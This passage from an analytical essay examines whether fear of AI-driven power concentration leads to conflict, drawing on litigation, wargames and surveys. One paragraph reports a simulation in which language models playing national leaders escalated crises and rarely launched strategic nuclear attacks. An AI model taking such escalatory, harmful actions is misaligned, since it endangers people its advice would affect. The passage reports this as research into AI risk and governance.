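A few people have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an apparent threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a protest group that wants to ban AGI. The group, which mainly fears human extinction, said it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Prosecutors said he had carried a document about the danger of extinction from AI. The same month someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis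 councillor who had supported a data centre and left a note that read "No data centers."

The note gives no reason for the objection, and the other two cases point to fear of extinction rather than dictatorship. The two fears overlap, since an AI that could kill everyone would have power that nobody could check. But someone who fears extinction would want to stop AI even if its owners were perfectly democratic. A handful of incidents is also weak evidence of what might happen if millions of people came to expect a dictatorship.

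### How institutions have absorbed these conflicts

So far, people have mostly pursued these disputes through courts, elections and markets. Anthropic sued the government, and the government complied with Lin's preliminary order for more than five months while it appealed. Not all officials agreed with the Pentagon. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company.

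Anthropic also had allies. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main rivals. The company still attracted investors. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report, says that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, the most any company had ever raised in an initial public offering.

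Fear can even strengthen the checks on power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites extended the vote because they feared revolution, which led to more democracy instead of class war. Fear of an AI-enabled coup could similarly persuade governments and companies to adopt the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose, such as auditing systems for secret loyalties and giving more than one group access to the best systems. These measures are much easier to introduce before anyone has the power to refuse them.

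The Anthropic case is less encouraging for smaller companies. In CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic says the Pentagon's ban has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could survive that loss and still pay for two lawsuits. More than a hundred of its business customers contacted it with worries about what might happen to them if they kept working with it, and associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If a contractor gives in quietly, the government gains power over it without any visible conflict.

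### Fear as a reason for emergency powers

A government could use fear of concentrated power to justify taking more power itself. People who believe that a company or a foreign rival is about to gain permanent control through AI may accept a government takeover of the technology that they would otherwise oppose. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so the government would have few companies to take over.

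Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that American officials have considered compelling an AI company to work for them. He also cited an "urgent national security interest" to justify acting against Anthropic without hearing from it first. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend his decision while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict." The emergency was the war with Iran, not a fear of superintelligence, but judges might defer at least as much to a president who said the country was about to lose its independence.

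Courts sometimes overrule leaders even in wartime. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in 1952 because he feared a strike would cut off weapons for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he obeyed. The check worked because he accepted the ruling, and because the officials running the mills for him would probably have obeyed the court even if he had not.

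In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, claiming he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces." Members of parliament got past the soldiers and police around their building and voted within hours to end it. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out his orders.

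## What games and surveys show

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence. Researchers have instead asked people to act out invented crises, or surveyed officials and voters about what they expect from AI. In a game, researchers can change what players believe about AI and keep everything else the same, which they cannot do with historical cases. Most games about AGI are less tightly controlled, because their designers mainly want to train people or collect ideas.

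### Governments that fall behind

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the AI race that researchers began developing in 2018. Typically, four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies, and compete for researchers, data and computing power. The people who run the game have drawn general lessons from 43 sessions held over four years.

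Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that companies in the game generally ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." The game's developers have become more worried about such attacks over time.

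MAIM theorists would expect these attacks, but Stalin and Mao responded to the American bomb by trying to catch up. The game's design may partly explain the difference. Its players know that AI may soon transform the world, and they suffer no real harm if they start a war. The people who ran the sessions said "sometimes" based on their impressions, not a measured rate.

Players also made international agreements but sometimes broke them. In one online game about AI, the player in charge of Alphabet, Google's parent company, openly broke an American-led agreement by researching AGI. The person who ran the game later wrote that a real company would have kept the work secret, and that dice should have decided whether it succeeded. How long an agreement lasts in a game therefore depends partly on how easily the rules let players cheat.

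In another game, which began about nine months before superintelligence, China bargained instead of attacking. Its players were willing to accept almost any deal that gave them a share of the future, because the United States could win without one. They could not get partners such as Brazil to back their counterproposal. One participant thought China could have been more aggressive, but it had little time to act. Players who expect to lose permanently may therefore attack or accept whatever deal they can get.

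### RAND's games about preventive attack

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether the United States or China would attack the other's AI industry, by military, cyber or other means, to take the lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The researchers want to know under what conditions players would attack, what makes the competition more or less stable, and how beliefs about the speed and timing of AI progress affect the risks players take.

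This is very close to the question of whether expecting concentrated power causes instability, but RAND describes the lessons from the first plays of the game as initial observations and hypotheses. They can suggest what might lead to an attack, but we can't use them to estimate how likely one is.

Predd, Chessen and Smith found signs that beliefs matter in an earlier RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025). In each of six runs, participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the government for help.

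Participants who thought that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress, while those more worried about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

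Participants' recommendations were linked to their beliefs, as we would expect if the claim were true. But this is only modest evidence that the beliefs caused the advice, because participants already held their beliefs when they took part. Someone who already wanted to confront China may find it easier to believe that whoever gets AGI first wins. Participants also did not simply accept the forecast, and wanted the government to be able to check the technical claims and judge quickly whether the first country's advantage would last.

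The designers also settled in advance one of the main disputes about China, whether it is racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that it is, but in the scenario American intelligence reported that it was. Participants could question the twelve-month deadline but had little reason to ask whether China was trying to build AGI. The exercise can show how advisers might respond to a Chinese crash programme, but not whether a real government would wrongly conclude that one existed.

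Six runs are also too few to estimate how often something would happen. Suppose players never recommended an attack in six runs of a game. If the true rate of attacks were 39 percent per run, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. With 43 runs, the chance of seeing none would be the same if the true rate were about 7 percent. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be, because the same people often design and run them all.

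RAND does not claim to measure such rates. Girven, who works on these exercises, wrote in late 2025 that his team had held 52 sessions of nine scenarios in a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. He wrote that the purpose was to help people prepare for AGI, not to predict what they would do. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, a game played only once or twice is useful mainly for learning how and why players reach their decisions. Two Moonshots is useful in this way because it shows that advisers who disagree about China may really disagree about how long an American or Chinese lead would last.

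### A randomised experiment

Researchers can test whether a belief causes a choice by randomly assigning players to different versions of a crisis. War on the Rocks recommends such games, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions for statistical tests.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran randomised crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This result is evidence against the idea that experienced people become more aggressive whenever a rival has better AI.

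The CSIS games are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A rival can have better AI without being about to gain permanent control, and ChatGPT was only a few months old when CSIS ran the games. Players who saw AI as another military tool may also have been well below the earlier worked example's threshold for attacking. A more direct test would be to describe the same Chinese project to two groups of officials, and tell one that China's lead would be permanent and the other that it would last three years.

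### Americans and language models playing China

The results of a game about two countries also depend on who plays the other country. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compares the decisions of people and an AI system in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. Americans played China, and the institute warns that they may have acted as Americans would in China's place. In a game about AGI, American players might assume that Chinese leaders share Silicon Valley's view of superintelligence, and so attack to prevent a defeat that real Chinese leaders might not expect.

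Researchers increasingly use language models as players, because a model can play thousands of times and costs far less than human experts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models simulating players with human experts in a crisis game of two moves. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, and the models would have been misleading predictors of the experts on the rest.

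In a more recent simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and in rare cases the models launched strategic nuclear attacks. These results do not show how presidents would behave, but they would matter more if leaders relied on such models for advice in a crisis, as Kreps thinks they might.

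### Games about unrest at home

RAND has also held games about politics within countries. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, usually with ten to sixteen players. The players included former officials, business leaders and AI experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

Players repeatedly feared that a few AI companies would resist oversight, capture the political process and become as powerful as governments. They also saw that racing China could worsen unrest at home, because AI might replace workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could help them. A government that races because it fears foreign domination may therefore turn more of its own citizens against it. But slowing down could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position, and the players found no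 easy solution.

Another set of seven games, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, used a scenario in which China exploited this anger. China first spread messages in the United States about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players concluded that such messages work mainly because people already distrust the government and AI companies. They also struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond.

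RAND's designers wrote the Chinese attacks into the story, so the games don't show that China would carry them out. The players' confusion about who was responsible is more informative, because officials who could not tell who had attacked a data centre might blame China for an attack by American protesters, or the reverse. Data centres already face local opposition, so officials could easily mistake foreign sabotage for the work of local opponents.

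### What national security practitioners expect

In surveys, people say what they think without having to decide anything. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 87 percent had worked or were still working for the American government, with a median of ten years' service. Their answers suggest that the belief that powerful AI is coming soon has spread well beyond AI companies:

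| Expectation or judgement | Result |
|---|---|
| AGI-like systems will exist by 2032 | 63% agreed |
| AGI-like systems will exist by 2035 | 80% agreed |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | median of 33% |
| That probability is at least 10% | 87% agreed |
| The risk of catastrophe is at or above what they find acceptable | 61% of those who answered both questions |

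Respondents expected systems like superintelligence about five years after AGI. Most of these practitioners evidently did not dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, although Rendall and colleagues suspected that many policymakers would. Still, more than 93 percent of them had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, so they probably take AI more seriously than most of their colleagues do. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 2032 figure.

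Expecting superintelligence is also different from expecting one country to use it to rule the rest. When respondents ranked threats to the United States, 72 percent put misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three, and automated disinformation came next. Adversaries could misuse AI to dominate other countries, but they could also use it to hack a power grid. Respondents ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond commanders' control as the greatest military danger. With nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. These dangers would exist even if nobody expected a permanent winner.

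Most respondents also did not want to race, despite their expectations. They leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed against safety, and would not have prioritized general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. This is some evidence against the idea that anyone who expects AGI soon will want to build it as fast as possible. But, as in the trust dilemma, an official can prefer a slower pace and still recommend acceleration because China seems unlikely to slow down.

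The 61 percent figure includes people who thought the risk was exactly as high as they would accept. Someone who accepts a 5 percent risk and estimates it at 5 percent, for example, has no objection to the present situation. Respondents also disagreed widely about how much risk was acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. It also organised the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, so it has an interest in results that favour caution, though this does not show that anyone distorted the answers. In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say that the respondents' judgement has not been enough to make their institutions act. Opinions about risk are therefore a poor guide to what a government will do, even when its own staff hold them.

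### American voters and AI researchers

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers how likely and how harmful they thought 18 dangers were, including an AI arms race, war between great powers, and authoritarianism.

Voters rated the dangers overall as more likely and more harmful than the researchers did, and the difference was about twice as large for harm as for likelihood. Voters were also more inclined to slow AI development. More than half of each group wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks, while only about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of researchers trusted technology companies to do it. These answers suggest that many people can worry about AI without wanting their own country to win a race.

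The survey also offers a little evidence about whether people connect authoritarianism with war. In both groups, people who thought authoritarianism would be especially harmful tended to say the same about war between great powers. When people rated how likely the two dangers were, this pattern did not hold in both groups. Even if it had, that would not show that people expected authoritarianism to cause war, since pessimistic people may rate every danger as likely.

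The researchers were not a representative group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 authors from leading machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 gift cards, but only 120 (1.5 percent) agreed to take part. The survey is also more than two years old, and AI has improved greatly since then, so voters may now think differently about its dangers and how fast it should be developed.

Everyone in this survey answered the same questions, so it cannot show whether talk of a race makes people more willing to race. Researchers could test this by telling everyone in a random sample that China is building AGI, and telling half of them that whoever gets it first will rule permanently. If 20 percent of those told only the first claim supported a cyberattack on China's data centres, compared with 35 percent of those told both, the second claim would be the likely cause of the difference.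 With 200 people in each group, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A president who saw that fear had increased public support for an attack would still have to decide whether to risk Chinese retaliation.
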